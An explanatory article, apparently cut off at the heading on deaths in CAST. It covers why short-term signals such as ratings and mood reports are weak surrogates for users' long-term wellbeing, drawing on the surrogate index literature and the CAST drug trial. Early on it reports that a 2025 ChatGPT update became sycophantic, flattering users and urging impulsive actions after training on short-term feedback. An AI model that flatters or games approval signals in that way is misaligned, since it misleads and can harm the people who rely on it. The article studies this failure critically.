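# Short-term surrogate measures for long-term wellbeing, and why they fail when optimized

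## What is a surrogate measure, and why would anyone need one for wellbeing?

A surrogate measure, or surrogate, is an early measurement that people use in place of an outcome that matters more but arrives late. Doctors track blood pressure because strokes may take decades to appear. Economists look at a young person's first earnings to learn about a whole career. Chatbot developers have the same problem with wellbeing. A conversation may help or harm someone in ways that show only weeks or months later, but they have to decide much sooner which version of the chatbot to release.

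When someone writes to a chatbot about the end of a relationship, the company may know by the next day whether she gave a reply a thumbs-up, how she answered a question about her mood, how long her messages were, and whether she came back. These are early conversational signals. The company cannot see the long-term outcome, which is how she is doing three months later. Many people use chatbots for this kind of support. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, a third of whom had turned to AI for company or emotional support in the previous year, mostly through general-purpose products such as ChatGPT.

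In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT, largely because of such signals. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company tried the new version on a small share of users and looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company finished the rollout on 25 April. It began to withdraw the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The episode shows that users can approve of a model that its makers, on reflection, think is bad for them. It doesn't prove that the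 update lowered anyone's wellbeing, because nobody followed those users for months.

### How researchers measure wellbeing

Researchers usually measure wellbeing with questionnaires. On the World Health Organization's WHO-5 (WHO, 2024), people rate five statements about the last two weeks from 0 (at no time) to 5 (all of the time). The Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ) measures depression, and the Generalized Anxiety Disorder scale (GAD) measures anxiety. Both come in long and short versions. *Psychometric properties and age- and gender-specific normative values* gives the wording of the PHQ-4, which takes two items from each. For loneliness, researchers mostly use a scale from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). *Measuring loneliness* (Gosling, Colle and colleagues, 2024) explains how to score its 20-item and 3-item forms, and *The social readjustment rating scale* reproduces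 the questions in the 3-item form.

| Scale | Sample item | Score range | A higher score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO-5 | "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits" | 0–25, times four for a 0–100 score | better wellbeing |
| PHQ-9 | "Little interest or pleasure in doing things" | 0–27 | more depressive symptoms |
| GAD-7 | "Feeling nervous, anxious, or on edge" | 0–21 | more anxiety |
| PHQ-4 | "Feeling down, depressed, or hopeless" | 0–12 | more distress |
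| UCLA, 20 items | "I lack companionship" | 20–80 | more loneliness |
| UCLA, 3 items | "How often do you feel left out?" | 3–9 | more loneliness |

Researchers also have rules of thumb for how large a change must be to matter to a patient. The threshold is 10 points out of 100 for the WHO-5, according to *A New Mental Health Mobile App for Well-Being and Stress Reduction*, a trial of an app for working women. It is 5 points out of 27 for the PHQ-9, according to *Evaluation of the Teaching Recovery Techniques community-based intervention for unaccompanied refugee youth*.

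Because these scales cover the past two weeks, they are slow to register change. Someone who fills in the WHO-5 right after a conversation is mostly describing the days before it. That is why Kirk and colleagues used two sets of measures in a four-week trial of chatbots. Participants rated their mood and how engaging they found the chatbot around each conversation, but filled in the WHO-5, the PHQ-4 and an eight-item UCLA scale only before and after the trial.

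None of these scales measures wellbeing directly, and their short forms are less precise. Gosling and colleagues gave both loneliness scales to 1,742 French midwifery students. The two performed similarly as continuous scores, but when the researchers used cut-offs to classify students as lonely or not lonely, the short form disagreed with the long one too often to be acceptable. Some researchers want to replace the questionnaire with a model that estimates a person's score from what they write. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by Google researchers, warns that without proper validation such estimates are only weak approximations that hold in one context. A company that trained on them would be using a surrogate for a questionnaire that is itself an imperfect measure of wellbeing.

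### How developers train a chatbot on a reward

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and changes its behaviour to get more of it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as the simplest example. The thermostat can switch the heater on or off, and it receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. Its policy, the rule that turns a temperature into a choice, is random at first. After many rounds of trial and error, the policy settles on a sensible rule, such as switching the heater on below 70°F.

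A chatbot's policy is the rule by which it chooses its replies. No thermometer exists for a good reply, so developers build a substitute, and the standard recipe runs like this:

1. Developers take a language model that can already continue text and train it on examples of questions with good answers, until it reliably answers questions.
2. They show people pairs of replies to the same prompt and record which one each person prefers. From these choices they fit a reward model, a second model that gives any reply a single score. The larger the gap between two scores, the more likely it should be that a person prefers the higher-scoring reply.
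3. The chatbot writes replies to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. Then the cycle repeats.

Training looks for the policy π that maximizes the average of *r*(*x*, *y*) − β · KL(π, π₀), where *x* is the prompt, *y* is the reply and *r* is the reward model's score. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from π₀, the model that training started with. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved, and developers choose β to set the strength of the penalty.

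This formula does not include long-term outcomes. As Lambert explains, the usual set-up treats one prompt and one reply as a complete episode, and the reply does not affect which prompt comes next. The reward scores a single reply and is available seconds after the chatbot has written it.

Suppose a company wanted to use the WHO-5 score at three months instead. If a user gets ten replies a day, the company has to work out which of about 900 replies affected a single score. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. It gets worse as the delay grows, because in three months people also change jobs, fall ill and fall in love, all of which affect the score. Many users will also never answer the follow-up. And the model may change before the results arrive. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it had released five major updates to GPT‑4o in about a year, or roughly one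 every ten weeks. At that pace, a three-month score would typically reflect the effects of a model the company had already replaced.

A company that cares about the long-term outcome has a strong reason to look for something it can measure right away. Whether a given signal is good enough depends on how the company wants to use it.

### Three uses of a surrogate

The least demanding use of a surrogate measure is to predict who will do well, and a correlation is enough for this. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two measurements rise and fall together across people. *UCLA Loneliness Scale (Version 3)* reports a correlation of 0.73 between people's loneliness scores a year apart, so last year's score alone accounts for about half of the variation in this year's. A company that wanted to offer extra support to users at risk of loneliness could identify them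 reasonably well from last year's score, without knowing why they were lonely. But this prediction doesn't show how chatbots affect loneliness, because people who were lonely last year tend to be lonely this year whatever software they use.

A company that wants to know whether a change to its chatbot helps people is asking about a treatment effect, which is the average difference an intervention makes to an outcome compared with not having it. Correlations are a poor guide to treatment effects because people who choose different things usually differed beforehand. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a study in which the conditions researchers assigned to people had no significant effect on the measured outcomes, while heavier voluntary use was associated with worse ones. Heavy use may have done some harm, or people who were already doing badly may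 have used the system more. A randomized trial avoids this problem by assigning people to versions by chance. The groups then differ at the start only by luck, so any later difference beyond what luck would produce must come from the version.

Randomization does not make the long-term outcome arrive any sooner, so researchers use a surrogate to estimate it early. Suppose a company gives a random half of its users a chatbot with a gentler tone, and their mood reports that evening are 4 points higher on a 100-point scale. In older data, people whose mood was 10 points higher scored 5 points higher on the WHO-5 three months later, which suggests the new tone will raise WHO-5 scores by 2 points. This estimate is right only if a one-point mood increase caused by the tone leads to the same difference in later wellbeing as a one-point difference between people in the older data, and if the tone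 affects wellbeing by no other route, such as keeping people up late or away from their friends. Economists have worked out when such a calculation is valid, often with several early measurements combined into a surrogate index. In medicine, surrogates have sometimes been badly misleading. The best-known case is CAST, a trial in which drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats increased deaths.

A surrogate has to be far more reliable as a training target than as a check on a single change. In the example of the gentler tone, a designer wrote one change for her own reasons and then checked its effect. A training algorithm produces an enormous number of small changes and keeps the ones that raise the score. It therefore tends to reinforce any way of writing that raises tonight's mood report, even if that writing does nothing for the person or harms them. So the link between mood and wellbeing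 has to hold for every policy that training can reach, including policies that write in ways hardly anyone has encountered and for which no data exist.

Thumbs-down ratings had helped OpenAI find faults; in the company's words, a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". Its April update also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift towards flattery, along with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone. The company did not isolate the effect of the ratings, so the case is only suggestive.

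### The proposal to train for long-term wellbeing

Some researchers nevertheless want developers to include long-term outcomes in training. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argue that companies should offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode that they optimize and evaluate for long-term wellbeing. They argue that because raters compare replies within a single session, training favours replies that please immediately, and business goals such as retention reinforce this. This does little damage for code or summaries, since people can judge the result immediately. But when someone asks for advice about their marriage, the reply they want to hear may not be the one that helps them. The paper gives the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. Answering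 "They're probably just busy" once is harmless, but repeating it over several weeks can delay an honest look at the situation, and ratings of single replies don't capture that harm.

They make three proposals:

- **Change the objective.** Training should reward later outcomes, such as less regret and steady progress towards a person's goals, as well as approval in the moment. *Position*, in its conference abstract, calls this "incorporating longitudinal metrics into training".
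- **Let users choose the relationship.** A concierge does what the user asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with them, and a coach challenges them.
- **Avoid paternalism.** The chatbot should briefly justify any pushback, and the user should always be able to overrule it.

The most serious objection that Anderson and colleagues consider is that follow-ups are too noisy, sparse and intrusive to train on. They concede much of this but reply that companies already optimize for engagement and retention, which may affect people's lives just as much and which nobody audits. That is a fair reply to anyone who defends current practice, but it does not show that a reward built from wellbeing data would do better. The paper reports no experiment that trained a chatbot on such a reward.

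The least demanding way to set the reward in the paper is to score each reply for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as whether it invites the user to see another person's side. The most demanding is to compare whole conversations by how people feel about them later. A value model falls between the two. It predicts from part of a conversation how things will turn out, so it can supply a reward at every step. Anderson and colleagues point to potential-based shaping, which rewards each step by the change in predicted outcome and does not alter which policy is best. That guarantee assumes that the reward still includes the real outcome. If a company drops the real outcome because it takes three months to arrive, the policy is only maximizing a prediction.

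The paper recommends using follow-ups sent to users days or weeks after a conversation first for evaluation and then, "where validated", as training signals. A company could run a careful trial, find that an early signal correctly forecast one new version's effect on wellbeing, and consider the signal validated. But the company would have tested the signal on a version that nobody had trained to raise it.

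## When can early outcomes stand in for a long-term one?

One way to estimate a chatbot's effect on later wellbeing is to multiply its effect on mood by the usual relation between mood and later wellbeing. This is the simplest case of a method that economists call the surrogate index. The index is a prediction of the long-term outcome from several early measurements and background characteristics. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) show when a treatment's effect on this prediction equals its effect on the long-term outcome, and how large the error can be when it doesn't.

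### How the surrogate index works

Researchers use the method when they have one dataset without the long-term outcome and another without the treatment. Suppose a company runs a trial of a new chat style. It knows which style each person received and how they felt during the first week, but it won't have their WHO-5 scores for another three months. It also has records of earlier users, none of whom used the new style, with the same first-week measurements and the WHO-5 scores that followed.

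| | Trial | Older data |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment (*W*) | available | missing |
| Surrogates (*S*) | available | available |
| Background characteristics (*X*) | available | available |
| Long-term outcome (*Y*) | missing | available |

The company combines the two datasets in three steps:

1. In the older data, it fits a formula that predicts the three-month WHO-5 score from the first-week measurements and from background characteristics such as age. The value of this formula for a given person is the surrogate index.
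2. It applies the formula to everyone in the trial, so that each participant has a predicted score.
3. It takes the average predicted score of people who had the new style and subtracts the average for people who had the old one. The difference is the estimated long-term treatment effect.

If the formula is linear, the company can multiply the effect on each surrogate by that surrogate's coefficient and add the results. In an invented example, the new style raises mood by 4 points and reliance on the chatbot by 5 points, both on 100-point scales. In the older data, an extra point of mood goes with 0.5 more points on the WHO-5 among people who rely on the chatbot equally. An extra point of reliance goes with 0.3 fewer points among people in an equally good mood. The predicted gain on the WHO-5 is 0.5 × 4 − 0.3 × 5 = 0.5 points.

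A company that measured only mood would predict a larger gain. Suppose that in the older data, people whose mood was 3 points higher also scored 1 point higher on reliance. The coefficient for mood alone is then 0.5 − 0.3 × ⅓ = 0.4, and the predicted gain is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 points, more than three times the prediction that uses both measures. The mood-only formula accounts for the harm from the reliance that usually accompanies a better mood, which is about 1.3 points for a 4-point rise. But the new style adds 5 points of reliance, so the formula leaves out the harm from the other 3.7.

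For this reason Athey and colleagues recommend using several surrogates. An education programme may raise wages by improving mathematics, language and social skills, and mathematics scores alone would miss the effects of the other two. Even two noisy measures of the same skill, such as a written and an oral exam, leave less bias than one. Combining the surrogates into an index also determines how much weight each one gets. Without an index, researchers often ignore the early outcomes that showed no significant effect and use their own judgement to weigh the others.

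### The three assumptions

The estimate is valid under three assumptions. In the table below, ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and *P* is the group a person belongs to, either the trial (*E*, for experimental) or the older data (*O*, for observational). *Y*(1) and *Y*(0) are the outcomes a person would have with and without the treatment, and *S*(1) and *S*(0) are the corresponding surrogate values.

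| Assumption | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfounded treatment | *W* ⊥ (*Y*(0), *Y*(1), *S*(0), *S*(1)), given *X* and *P* = *E* | Among trial participants with the same background, who gets the treatment has nothing to do with how they would fare with or without it. |
| Surrogacy condition | *W* ⊥ *Y*, given *S*, *X* and *P* = *E* | Among trial participants with the same surrogates and background, knowing who had the treatment says nothing more about the outcome. |
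| Comparability | *P* ⊥ *Y*, given *S* and *X* | People with the same surrogates and background have the same distribution of outcomes in the trial and in the older data. |

Random assignment guarantees unconfounded treatment. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the surrogacy condition in 1989 for clinical trials, in which doctors might measure tumour size instead of survival. Earlier writers had taken comparability for granted, and Athey and colleagues made it an explicit assumption. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes both conditions as requiring the relation between early and late outcomes to be the same, across the treatment and control groups for surrogacy, and across past experiments and the new one for comparability.

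These assumptions are enough because they let the company estimate the missing WHO-5 scores from older data. The company can sort the people who received the new style into groups with identical surrogates and backgrounds. By the surrogacy condition, each group's average WHO-5 score is the same as that of old-style users with the same surrogates and backgrounds. By comparability, it is also the same as the average for such people in the older data, which includes their WHO-5 scores. The company can therefore combine the group averages into one for everyone on the new style, do the same for the old style, and subtract one from the other. Because users were assigned to styles at random, the difference is a treatment effect.

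The surrogacy condition is hard to meet. The treatment must affect the outcome only through the surrogates, so a style that keeps people up late will break the condition unless the company also measures sleep. The surrogates and the outcome must also have no hidden common cause. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that such a cause can break the condition even when the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogates.

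An example by the economist David McKenzie in the World Bank's *Using a Surrogate Index to estimate long-term treatment impacts* draws on his work on wage subsidies for young women in Jordan. In the example, some women always work, some never work, and some work only while an employer receives a subsidy for them. In past records, women with jobs at 23 mostly have jobs at 30, because the records contain many women who always work and many who never do. A subsidy then raises employment at 23, but only among women who stop working when it ends, so the index predicts a gain at 30 that does not occur. Similarly, evening mood may predict later wellbeing largely because people with close friends have more of both. A chatbot that cheers up a lonely person improves her mood without giving her close friends, so her later wellbeing may not rise as predicted. A treatment can even improve the surrogate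 and worsen the outcome, which is known as the surrogate paradox.

Comparability is most doubtful when the two datasets come from different places or times. McKenzie would worry about a study that measured the early effects of job training in Guatemala and used Mexican social security records to predict the later ones. Older data can also contain the effects of other treatments. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) considers cases where good early results led people to receive further treatment. If a company used to invite its most cheerful new users to a wellbeing course, and the course helped, then part of the link between early mood and later wellbeing in the older data will be due to the course. The index will then overestimate long-term wellbeing for users of a new chat style offered without the course.

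### Why the two datasets cannot reveal a false assumption

A company can't test the assumptions behind the estimate with these two datasets alone, because neither contains both the treatment and the long-term outcome. Athey and colleagues prove that the three independence assumptions, taken together, have no testable implications.

For each trial participant, an analyst can find people in the older data with the same surrogates and background, pick one at random regardless of the participant's treatment, and copy that person's long-term outcome into the trial. The completed dataset satisfies the surrogacy condition and comparability by construction, and it agrees with everything the company has observed. This works for any pair of datasets, so no pattern in them could contradict the two assumptions, even if the assumptions are badly wrong.

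The company can still check overlap, the requirement that the older data include people whose surrogates resemble those of the trial participants. If the new style produces mood reports higher than almost any in the older data, the formula is extrapolating.

Testing the surrogacy condition itself requires waiting for long-term outcomes in at least some trials, as *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) also stresses. Researchers can then check whether long-term outcomes still differ by treatment among people with the same surrogate values.

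### How large the error can be

If the treatment is unconfounded but another assumption fails, the method still correctly estimates the treatment's effect on the index. The new style did raise predicted wellbeing, but actual wellbeing may have changed by a different amount.

Athey and colleagues derive a formula for the gap, meaning the true effect minus the index estimate. It is the sum of two terms, and each is an average over everyone in the trial:

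surrogacy bias = average of *d*(*S*, *X*) × *p*(*S*, *X*) (1 − *p*(*S*, *X*)) / [*p*(*X*) (1 − *p*(*X*))]

comparability bias = average of *g*(*S*, *X*) × (*p*(*S*, *X*) − *p*(*X*)) / [*p*(*X*) (1 − *p*(*X*))]

Among people with the same surrogates and background, *d* is the difference in average outcome between treated and untreated participants, and *g* is the difference in average outcome between the trial and the older data. *p*(*X*) is the share of participants with background *X* who got the treatment, which is one half in an evenly split trial. *p*(*S*, *X*) is that share among participants who also have surrogates *S*.

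Surrogacy bias is large when people with identical surrogates end up very differently depending on their treatment, and it is hard to tell from the surrogates which treatment they had. Comparability bias is large when the treatment shifts the surrogates strongly and the older data give wrong predictions for the surrogate values that become more common. A gap between the two datasets that is the same for everyone adds no bias, because it shifts the predictions for both groups equally and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

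A strong shift in the surrogates therefore shrinks the bias from failures of surrogacy and enlarges the bias from failures of comparability. In the extreme case, everyone who gets the chatbot's new style reports a mood that nobody who gets the old style reports. The surrogacy condition then holds trivially, since no two people with the same mood had different styles. But the estimate now depends entirely on comparability, because it is based on people in the older data who reached that mood without the new style.

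Athey and colleagues use clickbait to illustrate the danger. An informative advertisement interests some people in a product, and those people click and sometimes buy, so clicks predict purchases. A clickbait advertisement attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product.

Suppose that in the older data, which cover only informative advertisements, 10% of people who click go on to buy, and nobody else does. The company shows an ordinary advertisement to 10,000 people, of whom 200 click and 20 buy. It shows a clickbait version to another 10,000 and gets 1,000 clicks, but 800 of them come from people who would never buy, so sales stay at 20. An index built on clicks predicts 20 sales for the ordinary version and 100 for the clickbait, an estimated gain of 80 sales when the true gain is zero.

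Comparability fails because 10% of people who clicked in the older data bought something, but only 3.3% did in the trial (40 of 1,200). The surrogacy condition also fails, because 10% of those who clicked on the ordinary advertisement bought something, compared with only 2% of those who clicked on the clickbait. Comparability bias accounts for about 53 of the 80 phantom sales and surrogacy bias for the other 27, according to the two formulas.

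The 10% figure was correct for the advertisements in the older data, but not after someone found another way to get clicks. Athey and colleagues suggest adding time spent on the website as another surrogate, which should reduce the bias because uninterested visitors tend to leave quickly. They similarly argue that when schools teach to the test, several tests are harder to game than one.

A company willing to guess how badly the surrogacy condition fails can calculate a limit on the error. If *d* is always between −*c* and *c*, surrogacy bias is too. *Orthogonal Learner for Estimating Heterogeneous Long-Term Treatment Effects* (Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar limit for the effects on particular kinds of people. But *c* has to come from outside the two datasets. If the outcome has no maximum or minimum and nobody can justify a value of *c*, the data can't rule out any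 effect, however large or harmful.

### The GAIN job-training trial

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a case where the long-term effect was already known. In the late 1980s, the research organisation MDRC ran randomized trials of Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN), a California programme that helped people on welfare find work. The Riverside County trial assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Other researchers later followed both groups for nine years (36 quarters). Over that period, the programme raised the quarterly employment rate by an average of 6.4 percentage points.

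Athey and colleagues tested whether they could recover this number from early data. They treated Riverside as the trial and hid its long-term outcomes. For the older data, they used 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego and hid who had been in the programme. Their surrogates were each person's employment, earnings and welfare payments in the first few quarters. For comparison, they also made a naive estimate by assuming that the average effect on employment so far would continue.

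| Quarters of early data | Naive estimate | Surrogate index | Effect left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 0.4 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 | −0.4 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 | −0.5 |

All figures are in percentage points, and the true effect was 6.4. The last column shows how much difference the programme still made among Riverside participants with the same surrogate values and background. This difference should be zero if the surrogacy condition holds.

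With six quarters of data, the index gave an estimate of 6.1 points and the naive method gave 11.7. The programme's effect was large at first and then faded. The naive method did not account for the fading, whereas the index used data from the other counties on how employment usually develops after the first year and a half. The naive estimate took more than 25 quarters of data to come within two standard errors of the truth. The index's six-quarter estimate for earnings was also close, at a gain of $239 a quarter against a true gain of $249.

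With one quarter of data, the index gave an estimate of only 1.1 points, which was worse than the naive estimate of 4.9. Having a job in the first three months is a poor guide to the next nine years, and the programme helped in many ways that one quarter of records did not capture. The last column of the table supports this explanation, because 1.1 and the remaining 5.2 points add up to almost the full effect.

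Comparability did not hold exactly. With six quarters of surrogates, employment over the nine years was 1.1 percentage points lower for people in Riverside than for people elsewhere with the same early records and background, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The estimate was still accurate, probably because much of that gap affected both groups in Riverside equally and cancelled out.

The forecast is a little less impressive than it looks, because the outcome was average employment over all 36 quarters, including the six used as surrogates. Those six quarters contributed about 2 of the 6.4 points. For the remaining 30, the index in effect predicted an average gain of 5.0 points, which is still close to the actual gain of 5.3. A chatbot company using this week's mood to predict wellbeing at three months would not have the same advantage, because the three-month score doesn't include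 this week's mood in the way the employment average included the first six quarters.

The index was also more precise than the nine-year data. The paper's abstract reports a 35% reduction in standard errors, the usual measure of statistical uncertainty. *The Surrogate Index*, Opportunity Insights' summary of the work, gives the same figure, which dates from a 2019 version that used the four counties differently. In the published employment results, the standard error falls by more, from 1.2 points to 0.6. The index is more precise because it leaves out events that early records can't predict, such as a later illness or a factory closure, which add noise to the comparison between the groups.

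This precision can mislead, because a standard error doesn't include the risk that an assumption is false. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) describes a simulation in which the surrogate worked against the outcome. The true effect was 0.41, but the estimate from the index was −0.09, and none of the confidence intervals contained the true effect. Athey and colleagues show how much the GAIN estimates depend on the assumptions. When they dropped the surrogacy condition and kept comparability, six quarters of data were consistent with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. When they dropped comparability instead, the range was from a 7.6-point fall to a 19.4-point rise.

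### Tests on other trials

Athey and colleagues hope that researchers will build a public library of surrogate indices, and suggest that six quarters of employment and earnings might be enough for many job-training programmes. A later test by Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, is less encouraging. They used data from a randomized trial of Job Corps, another American programme, which trains disadvantaged young people. They randomly split the participants into two halves, hid the long-term outcome in one half and the treatment in the other, and predicted fourth-year earnings and employment from those in the second and third years. The random split guaranteed that the halves were comparable, so any systematic error had to come from a failure of the surrogacy condition.

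The index estimated that the programme raised fourth-year earnings by $7.05 a week, compared with $15.30 in the trial, and the share of weeks in work by 0.80 percentage points, compared with 2.87. When Hung and Chen compared people with the same surrogates, those in the programme still earned $8.60 a week more, which is enough to account for the $8.25 shortfall in the index's earnings estimate. But the trial's own earnings estimate is uncertain enough to be compatible with $7.05, and the $8.60 difference is only just statistically significant.

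The likely explanation is that young people in Job Corps spent time in training that they could have spent working, so at first they earned less. Low early earnings usually indicate lower ability or worse prospects, so a formula fitted to ordinary data predicted worse long-term outcomes from them, even though in Job Corps they were partly a sign of investment. Riverside's version of GAIN, by contrast, urged people to take any job they could find, so its benefits showed up in early employment. As with Job Corps, a chatbot that encouraged someone to have a difficult conversation with her husband might look harmful in that evening's mood reports, even if the conversation helped her in the long run.

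Hung and Chen also propose a correction that uses additional variables as stand-ins for the hidden common cause. The corrected estimate for earnings was $16.43, much closer to the truth, but its standard error was $7.92, more than twice that of the ordinary index.

*Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) reports the broadest test, which covers nine randomized trials in development economics that followed people for between 5 and 20 years. The treatments included cash grants in Uganda, deworming pills in Kenya and a programme against child marriage in Bangladesh. The trial closest to wellbeing tested cognitive behavioural therapy in Pakistan, with severity of depression as its main outcome. For each trial, Bernard and colleagues built an index from the control group, predicted the long-term effects, and compared the predictions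 with the actual effects. They repeated this with five prediction methods, each with and without background characteristics.

All ten versions of the index underestimated the effects on average, by 0.049 to 0.069 standard deviations (a measure of how much people normally differ). The true effects averaged 0.105, so the index's estimates were typically about half the true benefit. Its standard errors were about half those in the trials themselves, much as in GAIN.

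One of the two explanations Bernard and colleagues offer is that the surrogates missed some of the ways a treatment worked. Deworming, for example, may raise adult income through both schooling and social and emotional skills, so researchers who measure only schooling find only part of the gain. In the simulations in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, the surrogate index underestimated the effect by about 19% when a fifth of the effect did not pass through the surrogates.

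The other explanation, that the predictions varied far less than the real outcomes, is less convincing. Any sound prediction from incomplete information varies less than the outcome, and that alone doesn't distort the difference between two group averages if the surrogacy condition holds. Some prediction methods deliberately shrink their estimates towards zero, which could cause an underestimate, but ordinary linear regression doesn't do this and it underestimated by about as much.

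The index seems too unreliable to use as a lower bound on a treatment's benefit in a single decision, though Bernard and colleagues suggest that researchers could reasonably treat it as one. With their preferred method, the errors averaged −0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.089. If they followed a bell curve, more than a quarter of the estimates would be too high. The tendency to underestimate also depends on the missing effects having the same sign as the measured ones. In the invented chatbot case, a company that overlooks reliance misses a harm, so it overestimates the gain.

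The nine trials were also probably easy cases. Researchers tend to pay for a long follow-up when the early results are strong, and an index built from a trial's own control group avoids most comparability problems. A company that relies on records of last year's users would not have that advantage. Bernard and colleagues found that errors seemed to be larger when the gap between the surrogates and the outcome was longer and when treatments were more complicated, but the data were too sparse to be sure of either.

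Indices that predicted people's outcomes well were no better at estimating treatment effects than those that predicted them badly, though the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes ranged from almost zero to 0.92 across the trials. A variable can be an excellent predictor even if no treatment could change it. For example, last year's loneliness score predicts this year's rather well, but no chatbot can alter last year's score. An index built on that score alone would therefore estimate an effect of zero for every chatbot, whether it helped people or harmed them.

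## What happened when drugs were judged by surrogate endpoints?

Many drug trials measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure or tumour size, instead of strokes or deaths, so medicine has a long record of surrogates that predicted patients' outcomes well but misled doctors about treatments. Trials that use surrogates can be much smaller and shorter. *Surrogate End Points, Health Outcomes, and the Drug-Approval Process* (Psaty, Weiss and colleagues, 1999) estimates that a trial of a cholesterol drug typically needs around 100 patients for 3 to 12 months if it measures cholesterol, but often needs several thousand patients for four or five years if it counts heart attacks and other cardiovascular events.

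### Why doctors suppressed extra heartbeats

A heart attack can leave damaged muscle that disturbs the heart's rhythm. Many survivors have ventricular premature beats, early extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. These beats often cause no symptoms, but they worried cardiologists in the 1980s because survivors who had them were two to four times as likely to die as those who didn't.

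Extra heartbeats looked like a strong surrogate for the risk of death. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) cites earlier work in which rhythm disturbances predicted death independently of how well the heart pumped, suggesting that badly damaged hearts did not fully explain the link. Doctors also had a mechanism in mind. An extra beat can trigger ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart's electrical activity becomes chaotic and it stops pumping blood. Without an electric shock, the patient soon dies.

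Nobody had shown that removing the irregular beats saved lives. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, summarizes the earlier evidence. Beta-blockers had reduced deaths after heart attacks, but they do much more than steady the heart's rhythm. No other rhythm drug had shown a significant benefit, though most of the trials were small.

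The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already approved two popular drugs, encainide and flecainide, but not for preventing deaths in people who felt well. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) lists two approved uses: immediately life-threatening heart rhythms, and less severe rhythms that caused symptoms, if the doctor judged that the benefit outweighed the drugs' known tendency to make some patients' rhythms worse.

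The FDA had, however, accepted suppression of extra beats as evidence that such drugs worked. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) retells Bennett Holman's account of a conference that the FDA and drug companies held to decide whether trials should count deaths or extra beats. According to Holman, the experts disagreed, but the chairman, whom several companies supported, built a coalition for counting extra beats and prevented critical discussion. Leefmann accepts this account without checking it independently.

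Doctors then widely prescribed the drugs off-label. In April 1989, the drugs' manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, 2020) attributes this off-label use to the drugs' good results on the surrogate. According to the statistician Thomas Fleming in *Surrogate Endpoints And FDA’s Accelerated Approval Process* (2005), many doctors were so confident that they thought it unethical to give a control group a placebo.

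### How investigators selected drugs and patients by suppression

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began with a smaller study to find suitable drugs. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Pilot Study (CAPS), investigators randomly assigned 502 people who had recently had a heart attack to encainide, flecainide, moricizine, imipramine or a placebo, and followed them for a year. They counted a treatment as effective if it removed more than 70% of a patient's extra heartbeats and more than 90% of the runs of several in a row.

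Flecainide met this standard in 83% of patients, moricizine in 66% and imipramine in 52%, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmic Pilot Study* (2010). The placebo met it in 37%, because extra beats also became less frequent without treatment. Encainide and flecainide also seemed to be the best tolerated, with fewer adverse effects than the placebo. The investigators dropped imipramine and took the other three drugs into the main trial. The pilot study was too small to show whether any of the drugs affected deaths.

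The main trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), began in June 1987. It admitted people who had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none. During a preliminary run-in, doctors tried the drugs on each person at two dose levels and checked the results with a portable heart recorder. By 30 March 1989, 2,309 people had entered the run-in, and one of the drugs had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. Only these people were then randomly assigned to either the drug that had worked for them or a matching placebo.

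Investigators had chosen drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats, then selected patients whose extra beats the drugs suppressed. If suppression saved lives, the benefit should have appeared under this design.

### The deaths in CAST

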